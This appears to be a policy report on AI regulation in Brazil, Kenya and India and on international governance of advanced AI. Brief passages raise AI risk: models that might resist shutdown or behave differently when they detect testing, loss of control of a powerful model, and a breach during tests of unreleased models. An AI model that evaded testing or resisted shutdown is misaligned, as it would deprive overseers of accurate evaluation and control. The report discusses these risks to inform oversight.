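Suppose a company's recruitment software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. To stop this, a regulator needs a mandate that covers hiring software, investigators who can compare the results for men and women, and access to the tool or at least its records. It also needs enough independence to act if the employer is a ministry. The fine has to reflect the chance that an offender won't be caught. If repairing the software costs 100,000 dollars and the regulator catches one offender in ten, repair is cheaper only if the fine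 exceeds a million dollars.

### A new authority or an existing one

Most governments rely on existing bodies to govern AI. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Of these, 113 existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators.

An existing regulator can act at once because it already has powers, staff and a relationship with the companies. If a bank ignores its supervisor's guidance, the supervisor will probably ask about it at the next inspection. But the supervisor's powers limit what it notices. Schwab and colleagues point out that there may be no duty to report an AI failure that involves no suspicious transaction, data breach or outage. In many countries, no sector regulator covers recruitment software.

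A new authority can fill such gaps, but it takes years to build. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018 and created the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), now an agency, without extra spending or staff of its own (Souza, 2024). The ANPD had 50 civil servants in 2021 and 157 in 2025, according to its presentation to the Chamber of Deputies. It began exercising all its functions under *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), more than seven years after the law passed.

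In September 2025 the government also put the ANPD in charge of enforcing a new law on protecting children online. The 200 permanent specialist posts created that year must be filled by competitive examination, which had not yet been held in August 2026, judging by an ANPD vote on an information request. In 2025 the agency ran a selection process for up to 213 temporary staff, but it may lose what they learn when they leave.

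A Kenyan AI Commissioner would probably begin much as the Brazilian authority did, with a broad mandate and a few dozen people. A country with a small budget would do better to extend the mandates of its existing regulators and give them one shared team of engineers. A new authority becomes easier to justify once those regulators have seen enough AI cases to show what they cannot handle.

### How many rules are binding

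*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the legal force of AI rules. Researchers used public evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025 to check whether 135 national governments had a law, policy, strategy or guideline in each of 17 areas, such as children's rights, public procurement and redress. Each area in which a country had such a framework counts as one case. In the Global South, 78% of these cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

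The 78% leaves out areas with no framework. Countries in the South had frameworks in an average of 4.7 of the 17 areas, so about 6% of all possible combinations of country and area had a binding rule. In the North, the figure was about 38%.

Adams and colleagues also recorded 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition of the index, published in 2024, nine of them in Southern countries. These figures exaggerate the difference in effort between North and South, because the index counts EU law separately for each member state and each area. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the gains. Without those, Southern countries would have nine of the remaining 25, or 36%, although they make up 98 of the 135 countries.

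The count of nine gains may also understate what Southern governments did. Adams and colleagues report that Peru's decree of September 2025 alone set binding rules in 13 areas. They may have counted only areas where a binding rule replaced a non-binding one, or classed Peru's 2023 law as binding from the start.

A binding rule also needs someone to enforce it. Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies in only 28 countries (29 in another passage) and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22. Seventy countries had put their frameworks into practice through training courses and workshops, which are cheaper and unlikely to provoke opposition.

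Each country also receives a score out of 100. AI policies make up 60% of it, wider conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and the work of civil society organisations 10%. Brazil scored 63.3, the eleventh highest, India 41.8 and Kenya 39.5, against an average of about 35. A country loses points when researchers find credible reports that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance. One documented category of misuse cuts the score by 4%, and two cut it by 7%. Judging by their scores before and after the penalty, Brazil and India each had two categories and Kenya had one. Because the penalty depends on reports, a country with a free press may lose more points than one where nobody can report the abuse.

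A high score is therefore weak evidence that a regulator protects people. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites an analysis of seven AI-readiness indexes whose average correlation was only 33% to 47%. It also describes a hypothetical domestic worker in Amman who may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone else's phone, and who could not name an authority to complain to. Jordan has a data protection law and scores 40.5 on the index, slightly more than Kenya.

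### Institutes that can test but cannot act

Schwab and colleagues looked more closely at regulators in fewer countries. Their sample includes seven countries from the Global South as this report uses the term: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. It also includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments have far more money to spend, but it has no low-income countries.

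Five of the nine dedicated AI regulators are safety institutes, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia. They evaluate AI but have no enforcement powers. The other four appear to be the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan commissioner, a post so far only proposed in a bill that a Senate committee wants to drop. So none of the seven Southern countries currently has a dedicated AI regulator with enforcement powers.

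Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but none had made that body responsible for detecting breaches of bans. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions on uses, capabilities or outcomes of AI, and 56% did not mention detection. Only about eight assigned monitoring to anyone other than the party bound by the ban. Absolute bans were the least likely to include a way to detect breaches, partly because many are in criminal laws that rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

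If India's institute found that a popular chatbot readily produced sexual images of real children, it could report this to the IT ministry but could not order the company to fix the chatbot.

Governments have a reasonable case for keeping testing separate from punishment. Developers may be more willing to give an institute access if its findings do not lead straight to a fine, and most institutes depend on that cooperation. A government could keep the two separate but require a named regulator to respond to every serious finding within, say, 30 days and to publish its reasons if it takes no action. This would add little to the institute's budget.

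Schwab and colleagues recorded the legal powers of each body but not its staff or money. An agency with wide powers and three investigators would therefore look stronger in their data than it is.

### Brazil, Kenya and India compared

| | Brazil | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | ANPD, a regulatory agency | Data Protection Commissioner | IT ministry, with a separate Data Protection Board |
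| Independence | Directors with fixed terms | One six-year term, with no reappointment | A minister heads the ministry; the government appoints the board |
| Highest data protection fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 250 crore rupees |
| Foreign company in an AI or biometric case | Meta, Tools for Humanity | Tools for Humanity | X |

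Brazil, with about 213 million people, had 0.7 civil servants per million at its data protection agency in 2025. Including contractors and interns, the agency's workforce was 218, or about one per million. Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, expect a potential workforce of more than 400 in 2026, or almost two per million. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has about 1,000 staff, or roughly 15 per million.

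Staff per million people is a poor target for a small country. At Brazil's 2025 ratio, Kenya's office would need about 42 people and India's more than 1,000. But a case against a foreign AI company takes about as many lawyers and engineers in Kenya as in Brazil. A staff of 42 that also had to handle complaints about schools, lenders and nightclubs would have little time for such a case.

India has budgeted little for AI safety. In March 2024 the government approved 10,372 crore rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. It allocated 4,563 crore to computing capacity and 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total, to safe and trusted AI, the part of the programme that includes the AI Safety Institute. The safety allocation is roughly 2.3 million dollars, or less than half a million a year, though the government may have added money since.

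India's Data Protection Board can impose the largest fines of the three. But the November 2025 rules that set it up give it four members and allow companies 18 months to comply with most of their duties, so it has had little chance to build a record on AI.

In 2022, Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner imposed the maximum fine on the Kenyan arm of Oppo, a Chinese phone maker, for using a person's photograph on Instagram without consent. The law caps fines at five million shillings or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, so the Commissioner cannot fine even the largest multinational more than five million shillings. Changing "lower" to "higher" would deter large foreign companies more than hiring dozens of investigators would.

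The Brazilian agency issued its first fine in 2023, charging a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais (about 2,600 dollars). The agency's caseload has since moved towards larger questions. *A Atuação da ANPD em 2025* (Palhares and Villela, 2025) lists biometric data, transfers abroad and children among the areas of its most notable cases that year. The agency has four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to MLex's *ANPD approves Priority Topics Map for 2026–27*, and the vendor Brownpipe lists AI and data processing by public bodies among them. Brazilian law does not let the agency fine public bodies, so against a ministry it has to rely on measures such as warnings, publicity and orders to block or delete data.

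### How Brazil made Meta change its plans

In June 2024 Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train generative AI on people's public posts. On 2 July the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it did not comply. The authority objected to the legal basis Meta relied on, its unclear explanations, the obstacles for users who wanted to refuse, and the risks for children.

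The authority refused Meta's request to reconsider, and Meta suspended some of its generative AI features in Brazil. On 30 August the authority lifted the order after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would notify users, give people with or without an account a simpler way to opt out, and, for the time being, exclude data from under-18s' accounts. The case took less than two months, and the authority had only 141 civil servants that year.

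The fine can hardly explain this result. At about 9,000 dollars a day, a full year of disobedience would have cost Meta 3.3 million dollars, and its revenue in 2024 was about 165 billion. Several other things helped:

- Brazil's data protection law covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Brazil.
- The authority could issue an interim order itself, without first going to court.
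- Meta had more than 100 million users in the country and a local subsidiary, so leaving would have been expensive.
- Meta had paused the same plan in Europe weeks earlier, at the Irish regulator's request.

The evidence was also public. Officials could read the privacy policy and try the refusal form, so they did not need to examine a model. A case about a biased recruitment tool would be much harder, because the regulator would need the applicants' records and someone able to analyse them.

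The outcome fell short of what privacy campaigners wanted, because Meta could still train on Brazilians' posts unless they objected. People who missed the notification probably never objected.

In Kenya, the American company Tools for Humanity scanned people's irises in return for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency. The Data Protection Commissioner's office told it to stop in May 2023, but the company ignored the regulator and kept scanning until the interior ministry suspended the project that August. Campaigners then took the case to the High Court, which in May 2025 ordered the company to delete the data. Brazil's data protection authority banned payment for iris scans in January 2025, within three months of the project's launch there.

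Larger fines can work for a country with a large market. Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of users' data, after an investigation of more than three years. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, a threat that would worry a smaller country more.

### Whether soft rules suit countries that are still learning

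National AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These governments can argue that it is too early for binding law, because a guideline is easy to correct while a bad statute may stay in force for years and drive away small developers. Kenya's bill, which includes prison terms for directors, somewhat supports this argument.

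Voluntary rules may also bring more problems to light, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report them. India's governance guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents that would not expose anyone to penalties for reporting.

Some evidence suggests that soft rules can change behaviour. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the industry at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. A Japanese expert said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence.

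In Japan and the Emirates, the authority behind the guidance could withhold a contract or a licence. Most soft rules lack that backing. Of the 181 recommendations in Schwab and colleagues' sample, 126 had no enforcement power behind them. A Canadian expert said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

India's IT ministry has made demands of platforms both with and without a clear legal consequence behind them. In March 2024 it told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models in India. Start-ups and investors protested, the legal basis was doubtful, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. In January 2026, after X users made sexualised images of women with the platform's chatbot, Grok, the ministry gave X 72 hours to act and warned that it could lose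 its legal immunity for what users post. Indian officials said that X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

But the ministry's power over X is also a reason to want an independent regulator, because a minister who can threaten to remove a platform's immunity over fake nudes can make the same threat over criticism of the government.

Soft rules are also supposed to lead to better law, but there is little evidence that they do. Between the two editions of the index, countries in the Global South accounted for 203 of 306 new cases in which a framework covered an area, but for only nine gains in enforceability. The editions were only two years apart, and nine may be an undercount. Still, a government learns little from a guideline if nobody records who follows it. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 45% of the South's cases, compared with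 66% of the North's, though lack of money may explain much of that difference.

A government that wants to start with mostly voluntary rules can set an end date for them. For example, a regulator that already licenses the companies concerned could issue guidance for two years and make only incident reporting compulsory. Afterward, the regulator would publish what companies reported and recommend which parts of the guidance should become law.

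## Taking part in decisions on advanced AI

A regulator in Nairobi or Brasília can act once an AI product reaches its country. By then, a company abroad has already decided whether to train a more powerful model, which tests it must pass, when to release it and who may use it. These decisions matter most for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general models, because a serious mistake could harm people everywhere. Criminals could use such a model to shut down hospitals in several countries at once, or its developers could lose control of it.

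### Who decides now

A few companies make most decisions on advanced AI, and usually only their home governments can overrule them. The United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing and meeting summary from the American think tank Brookings.

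The US government has so far combined light rules with sudden interventions. A June 2026 executive order lets developers choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to their models before release. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models are covered, but requires no licence. The same summer, the government put the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on hold. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip and AI supply chains, then sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A Brazilian court whose drafting tool runs on an American model has no part in the pre-release review or in decisions to put a release on hold.

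International bodies handle narrower questions, such as what evidence governments should share, how to test models and who gets help with computing. None of the bodies in the table can order a company to stop training a model.

| Body | Brazil | India | Kenya | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its AI Dialogue | Member | Member | Member | Appoint the scientific panel, discuss policy |
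| G20 | Member | Member | Only through the African Union | Issue statements by consensus |
| BRICS | Member | Member | Not a member | Issue joint statements |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Not a founder | Not a founder | Founder in 2024 | Develop shared testing methods |
| G7 summit, June 2026 | Invited | Invited | Invited | Issue declarations by seven rich democracies |

A country's membership in an international body is a poor guide to its capacity to govern AI. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes before it had an institute of its own. A member's attendance can also depend on the host country. In November 2025, President Trump said the United States would not invite South Africa, a full member of the G20, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

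### What the meetings of 2026 produced

India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of advanced AI, and India moved the emphasis to access and development. Many hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, but it produced more investment than binding commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

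Eighty-six countries and two international organisations initially backed the New Delhi declaration (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026), and the total later reached 91. The United States and China both signed. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris, and the lack of concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration probably made it easier to sign. India influenced what governments discussed, but there is little sign that it changed how any company trains or releases models.

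The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 163 delegations, so 30 countries were missing. The UN encourages donors to fund travel for delegates from developing countries, but contributions are voluntary.

The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses, tried to combine these priorities by calling for countries to build "capacity, not access alone". The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later ones.

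The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report in Geneva. The panel's 40 experts serve until February 2029. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. They decided against making policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

China used its July conference in Shanghai to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought the organization offered few clear commitments and noted that few African countries had joined. Companies also have formal seats on a new commission of about 44 members, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. It includes the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

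The most ambitious current proposal comes from Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
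- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

No text of the compact exists yet. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain has no dedicated AI law and wants an international agreement before it writes one, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This order makes some sense, because a strict law in one country could push AI development elsewhere. But Brazil's senators, who have already passed a bill, may wonder why they should accept safeguards that Britain has yet to impose on itself.

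### A seat and influence

A government has a seat in an international body if it may attend, speak or vote there, and it has influence if its participation changes the outcome. One way to look for influence is to compare a government's requests with successive drafts of a text, which is possible for Kenya's work on the UN scientific panel.

In UN negotiations on AI governance, Kenya represented the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. Kenya's lead negotiator was Tony Oweke, a diplomat at the country's UN mission, according to Mwaniki's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (2025). In a March 2025 statement, the Group of 77 asked for governments to elect the leading members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI and "strongly" rejected a selection committee. CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy, tracks the drafts of the resolution on the panel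 in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

| Text | Who chooses the experts |
|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers |
| Revised draft, 15 May 2025 | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General |
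| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts; the General Assembly appoints them |

The bloc got rid of the committee, and the Assembly gained the final decision on every expert. Six months later, the United States objected to the panel and demanded a vote. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Under the first draft, the Secretary-General alone would have named the 20 experts in charge of the panel's work, so the panel could not have pointed to such a vote.

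The bloc also failed to get much of what it wanted, including government representatives on the panel, fellowships for researchers from the South, and a Dialogue that would lead to policy recommendations and stay in one city so that poorer delegations could follow it. Instead, the Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York and ends in a summary by its co-chairs. An early plan for a UN resolution on AI governance shrank to a declaration and then to consultations on "common understandings". The Secretary-General still drew up the list of 40, and the Assembly voted on it as a whole.

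How much credit Kenya deserves is uncertain, because other governments may have disliked the committee too, and much of the press's praise for Kenya comes from Kenyan officials. But the Group of 77 (2025) also thanked Kenya for eight months of negotiation when the Assembly adopted the text.

Kenya's influence came from speaking for a bloc of about 70% of the UN's members, but this role also limited what it could say. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the bloc's statement to the Geneva Dialogue did not mention human rights. Uruguay, which had spoken for the bloc at the Assembly in February, mentioned them in its own national statement.

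### Three tests of legitimacy

An international rule on AI will ask people to accept decisions made far away. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy that comes from people's participation in decisions and legitimacy that comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between. Three tests for AI rules follow from this work:

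- **Say:** can the people a decision affects influence it, directly or through someone who answers to them?
- **Procedure:** are the steps public, do the same rules apply to everyone, and can someone challenge a mistake?
- **Results:** does the decision protect people in practice, including those with little power?

The UN panel does fairly well at giving countries a say, though 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote on its members. Its record on procedure is mixed. Three UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but the American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, according to Inquirer, and Britain urged the panel to publish how it would write reports and settle disagreements. The panel's results are hard to judge because it produces evidence, which protects people only if governments use it.

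The tests can also conflict. When governments have more control over scientists, the public has less reason to trust the science. To reconcile the two, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that a separate advisory council could review the panel's annual report, while the experts would still write it.

### An equal voice for every affected state

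Many people think every country that advanced AI affects should have an equal voice in governing it. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that rich countries and large companies set the standards for AI, while most of the world has to adopt systems designed for other conditions. Exclusion from rule-making then deepens this dependence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly said in Geneva that AI was too consequential for a few to shape (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

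The argument is strongest for catastrophic risk. If a company lost control of a powerful model, a farmer in Bihar could lose as much as an engineer in California, though most of the profits would have gone to the engineer's country. Owning a machine doesn't normally entitle someone to expose a neighbour to serious danger. If this is right, the farmer is owed a say in decisions about such models, whether or not India has AI experts.

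Giving states an equal voice doesn't give their people an equal voice. Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassador will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue, has about 50,000 people and the same vote in the Assembly as India, which has 1.4 billion. Governments may also want different things than their citizens do. A finance ministry, for example, might accept cheap computing in return for staying silent about surveillance. Governments and other groups differed in their Geneva submissions, which is some evidence of this, but the other groups were companies, academics and campaigners who chose to write in, and they may not represent ordinary citizens either.

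Parliaments can give citizens some say in international agreements on AI. In Brazil, Congress must approve treaties that impose serious obligations on the country. Kenya's treaty law of 2012 requires the National Assembly to consider a treaty, with public participation, before the government ratifies it. In India, the cabinet can conclude a treaty without a vote in parliament. Governments can agree quickly on a non-binding text like the New Delhi Declaration because it requires no parliamentary review or public participation, but citizens then have almost no say in it.

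While states were negotiating the panel's terms, Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital policy organisation, warned that a purely state-led selection of experts would undermine inclusion. Kenya's victory therefore looks better to people who trust governments to represent them. Governments could address much of the criticism by publishing their negotiating positions a month in advance and answering the main objections. Kenya did something similar at home when it invited public comment on its judiciary's AI policy.

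### Letting the states with the technology go first

Others would start with the countries that control the technology. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presents Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed extending such an agreement through an international organisation that would certify whether each country enforced minimum AI safety standards. Its members would refuse to trade in AI-related goods with countries that did not.

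The best reason to start with a small group of governments is speed. The UN agreed to create its scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel presented its first report 22 months later. According to that report, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew about 9- to 45-fold in those 22 months. If a dangerous model could appear within a year or two, 193 governments may agree on a rule too late to help. Two governments that control 90% of the largest computing capacity could act on their own.

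A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, but a small group of states can change what others do. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, including Brazil and India but not Kenya. In February 2024 it placed Kenya on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which can make foreign banks more cautious, and the following year Kenya tightened its laws. Similarly, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports, and in 2008 India needed an exemption from that group to trade normally in nuclear goods.

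So a club can enforce rules on outsiders, at least if it controls something they need. It does badly on the say test, though the anti-money-laundering body lets non-members take part through regional groups. Whether it passes the results test depends on its members' motives, since they could limit dangerous training to protect everyone or limit only outsiders' training to protect their own market. Outsiders would have more reason to accept the club if it published its standards, applied them to its own members first and admitted any country that met them.

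The small group could act faster than the UN, but its two main members, the United States and China, are among the hardest governments to bring together. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the American delegate told the UN in February, adding that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. Participants at the Brookings meeting expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models.

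### Capacity at home before a seat abroad

Many governments in the South would put money and staff ahead of diplomatic status. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, did not reject representation but called for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made. Albayaydh and Flechais do not reject representation either, but they argue that a government that wins a seat on a body that sets AI standards has closed a gap in participation without showing that the standard can be understood or enforced in people's homes.

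A delegate with no technical advisers can do little except choose between texts that others have written. An Indian seat on a committee about frontier models would also not have helped the widow in Telangana who lost her food ration because of a record-matching error about who owned a car. She needed an official with the authority and time to check the record.

Courts and ministries can build capacity by governing ordinary AI tools, which they have to do anyway, and some of the skills carry over to advanced AI. An official who has kept a register of these tools knows to ask which model version is running, and one who has negotiated with a supplier can recognise a promise that leaves out the important part. Courts that use AI in Malayalam or Swahili may also notice failures that a laboratory in San Francisco has never tested for.

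Evaluating the dangers of an advanced model differs from checking a transcript, which a clerk can compare with the recording. Evaluators have no such record to show whether a model would resist being switched off, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. They also need access to the model before release, a lot of computing power and specialists whom companies pay very well. India set aside about 2.3 million dollars over five years for safe and trusted AI. Britain's latest budget added 500 million pounds for a package that includes testing advanced models, though it also covers cyber defence and protection for schools and hospitals.

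Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's institute. Kenya or India could use this offer to get help with specific questions, and would learn more if their own staff took part in the tests. But a country that relies on British evaluators must trust them to choose the right tests. Brazil, India and Kenya could form a small joint team, perhaps 20 people, and ask Britain to train it.

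Building capacity first can take too long. Brazil's data protection agency took more than seven years to begin exercising all its functions. If governments waited that long to join negotiations on advanced AI, companies and powerful states would settle the main questions without them. Negotiating also builds capacity, as Kenya's diplomats presumably found during their eight months on the UN text.

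### Regional and sovereign alternatives

Some governments and campaigners would rather build their own approach to AI governance than seek more influence in processes led by others. The *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, called on the UN Dialogue to deliver an AI paradigm led by the Global South and based on rights, development and environmental limits. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro that gave the UN the central role in AI governance.

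The African Union takes the idea further in its continental AI strategy, which its executive council endorsed in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy's four categories of risk: environmental harm, failures of AI systems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The EU's AI Act doesn't sort risks this way. A country whose rivers have been polluted by mining and oil spills has good reason to worry about where a data centre gets its water, which might be a side issue in a European template.

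The strategy is not binding. Okolo and Raji count only about 13 African countries that had their own national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. A regional body shares the UN's representation problem because its officials answer to governments, some of which hold no competitive elections.

The best argument for regional or sovereign alternatives is that they let governments refuse terms they disagree with. India joined Pax Silica during its AI summit in February 2026, and Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina were among the countries that followed in June. If a government signs because it fears losing access to American chips or models, its signature is weak evidence that it agrees with the terms. The same is true of a government that joins China's new organisation to get a data centre.

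An agreement made under pressure can still be meaningful, since governments nearly always sign treaties knowing that refusal would have some drawbacks. It depends on how bad the alternative is. A country's consent means more if it could refuse and still get a tool good enough for its courts and hospitals. A ministry can test this by working out what it would do in the year after a refusal, including which model it would switch to.

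Open-weight models make countries less dependent on suppliers, because a supplier cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought that Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than the Chinese government had through diplomacy. But they also saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. If the African Union bought computing and negotiated licences for its 55 member countries, each would have a better option than acting alone, provided they could agree on terms.

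Regional rules, however, offer little protection against the dangers of advanced AI itself. If someone on another continent loses control of a powerful model, an African standard cannot keep the consequences out. Independence is therefore most useful for deciding how a country uses AI, though it also strengthens a government's position in negotiations over dangers it cannot keep out alone.

### A duty to report incidents

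Courts and ministries could use Britain's call for developers to report incidents quickly more directly than any other part of the Manchester Compact. If the call became a binding duty, the developer of a highly capable model would have to report any serious incident within 72 hours to its home government and to the government of every other country where it offers the model. Serious incidents would include major harm to users, theft of the model and break-ins by a model during testing.

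An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why outsiders need this information. Tanner and colleagues report that internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a site where developers worldwide share models and data, were breached during tests of unreleased OpenAI models. A Nairobi start-up that keeps its Swahili model there would want to know the same day, so it could change its passwords and check its files.

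Brazil and India have a strong say in the G20 because it works by consensus, so either could block a text it disliked. Kenya would have to persuade the African Union, which represents 55 countries as a single member. As host, Britain could invite Kenya as a guest, as France did for the G7. If the duty took the form of a treaty, lawmakers in Brazil and Kenya could examine it, while India's cabinet could accept it without parliament's approval.

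The procedure would depend on who decides which incidents count as serious. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident because different methods would make reports hard to compare. A global rule would need the same agreement among many more governments, and it would need to treat them equally. If the US government received the full report and Kenya received only a summary weeks later, the reporting duty would formally cover Kenya but give it little to act on. Some details must stay confidential because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the developer could send every government the same confidential report at the same time. A joint technical group that includes members from the South could settle disputes over whether a company should have reported an event.

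The results test is about what governments do with a report once they have it. Brazilian judges issue roughly 145,000 decisions per working day, or nine per judge. Suppose judges used a model in a tenth of their decisions, and its developer discovered that an update had made it leave evidence out of summaries. If the warning arrived after three working days, about 43,000 decisions could be affected. California's law gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents. That period can include 11 working days, after which the number would be about 160,000.

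Brazil's courts would then need to know which tools ran on the model. The CNJ's register, Sinapses, should record this, but most projects were missing from it in 2025, so the CNJ would have to contact many courts directly. A ministry or company would have no such register to check.

India's IT ministry could pressure a company fastest, as it did with X over sexualised images. Warning the courts would be slower, because the Supreme Court's proposed registers are still in draft and each of the 25 High Courts would have to pass the warning down to lower courts.

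Kenya's Chief Justice could probably warn every court within a day. Warning institutions outside the judiciary would be harder, because the Data Protection Commissioner covers only incidents involving personal data and a Senate committee wants to drop the AI bill. Kenya would gain most from naming one office to receive incident reports and giving it a list of contacts in hospitals, banks and ministries. This would cost a few salaries and need no new regulator.

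Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so they protect people better against repeated faults than against a first catastrophe. A limit on training the most powerful models would apply before anything went wrong. Brazil, India and Kenya would lose few projects, because none of them trains models near the frontier, but the limit could delay better medicines or cheaper tools that would otherwise reach them. It could also lock in the lead of companies that had already trained their models. Its success would depend almost entirely on the United States and China, whose governments would have to inspect the computers used for training.

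The three countries don't have to choose between the two. Brazil and India could support a training limit on condition that it applies to the United States and China as well as to newcomers, and that some of the inspectors come from outside those two countries. They could also insist that Kenya receives each report required under the reporting duty at the same time as the United Kingdom.
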